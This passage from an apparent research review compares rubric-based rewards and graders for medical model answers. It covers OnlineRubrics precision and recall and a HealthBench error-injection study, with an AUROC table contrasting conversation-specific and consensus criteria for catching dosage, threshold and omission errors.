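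Comparing two models' answers is less likely to reveal an error that both models make. Ryu and colleagues used the untrained model as the control, so a misconception present before training could appear in both answers and be missed. The model that compares the answers also has to be able to recognize the error. The method suits training better than benchmarking, because scores from a rubric that keeps changing are hard to compare.

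In their experiment, OnlineRubrics produced the highest recall of any reward in the table, but precision stayed low. The factual correctness rating rose from 3.77 with the weighted sum to 4.05, recovering about a quarter of the loss. The added criteria seem mostly to have led the policy to include more content.

Ryu and colleagues also tried a version of the precision objective that judged sentences by new criteria, written at each training step from the policy's current answers. Its precision was 39.3, lower than the 47.7 achieved with two fixed questions about correctness and necessity.

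### Naming the facts or looking them up

Results for individual HealthBench criteria show when it pays to name a fact in advance. In the error-injection experiment, Farrow and colleagues compared conversation-specific criteria that concerned the altered content with consensus criteria. These are the paired AUROCs for single criteria:

| Error type | Relevant conversation-specific criteria | Consensus criteria |
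|---|---|---|
| Threshold error | 0.638 | 0.501 |
| Dosage error | 0.616 | 0.511 |
| Omission | 0.589 | 0.504 |
| Treatment error | 0.677 | 0.667 |
| Over-triage | 0.604 | 0.651 |

The consensus criteria were no better than chance at catching dose errors, threshold errors and omissions. Only criteria about the particular drug, number or step helped with these. Both kinds of criteria did about equally well on treatment errors and over-triage, which change the overall advice.

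Someone has to foresee which facts will matter before a rubric can check them, and nobody had done so for most of the dosage and threshold errors. A grader can apply its own knowledge to any sentence, but GPT-4.1 caught fewer than a third of the dosage errors even when given a criterion for finding them. Searching for evidence caught most of the dosage errors that had left the rubric scores unchanged, but it also flagged many original statements that nobody has verified.

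Search can't replace the physician's list for catching omissions, because an omission leaves no claim to look up. It might therefore make sense for physicians to concentrate on the steps and warnings an answer must contain, and to leave doses, cut-offs and citations to a search of reliable medical sources. Farrow and colleagues tested criteria and search separately, and only on finished answers, so it is unknown how well the combination would work as a training reward.
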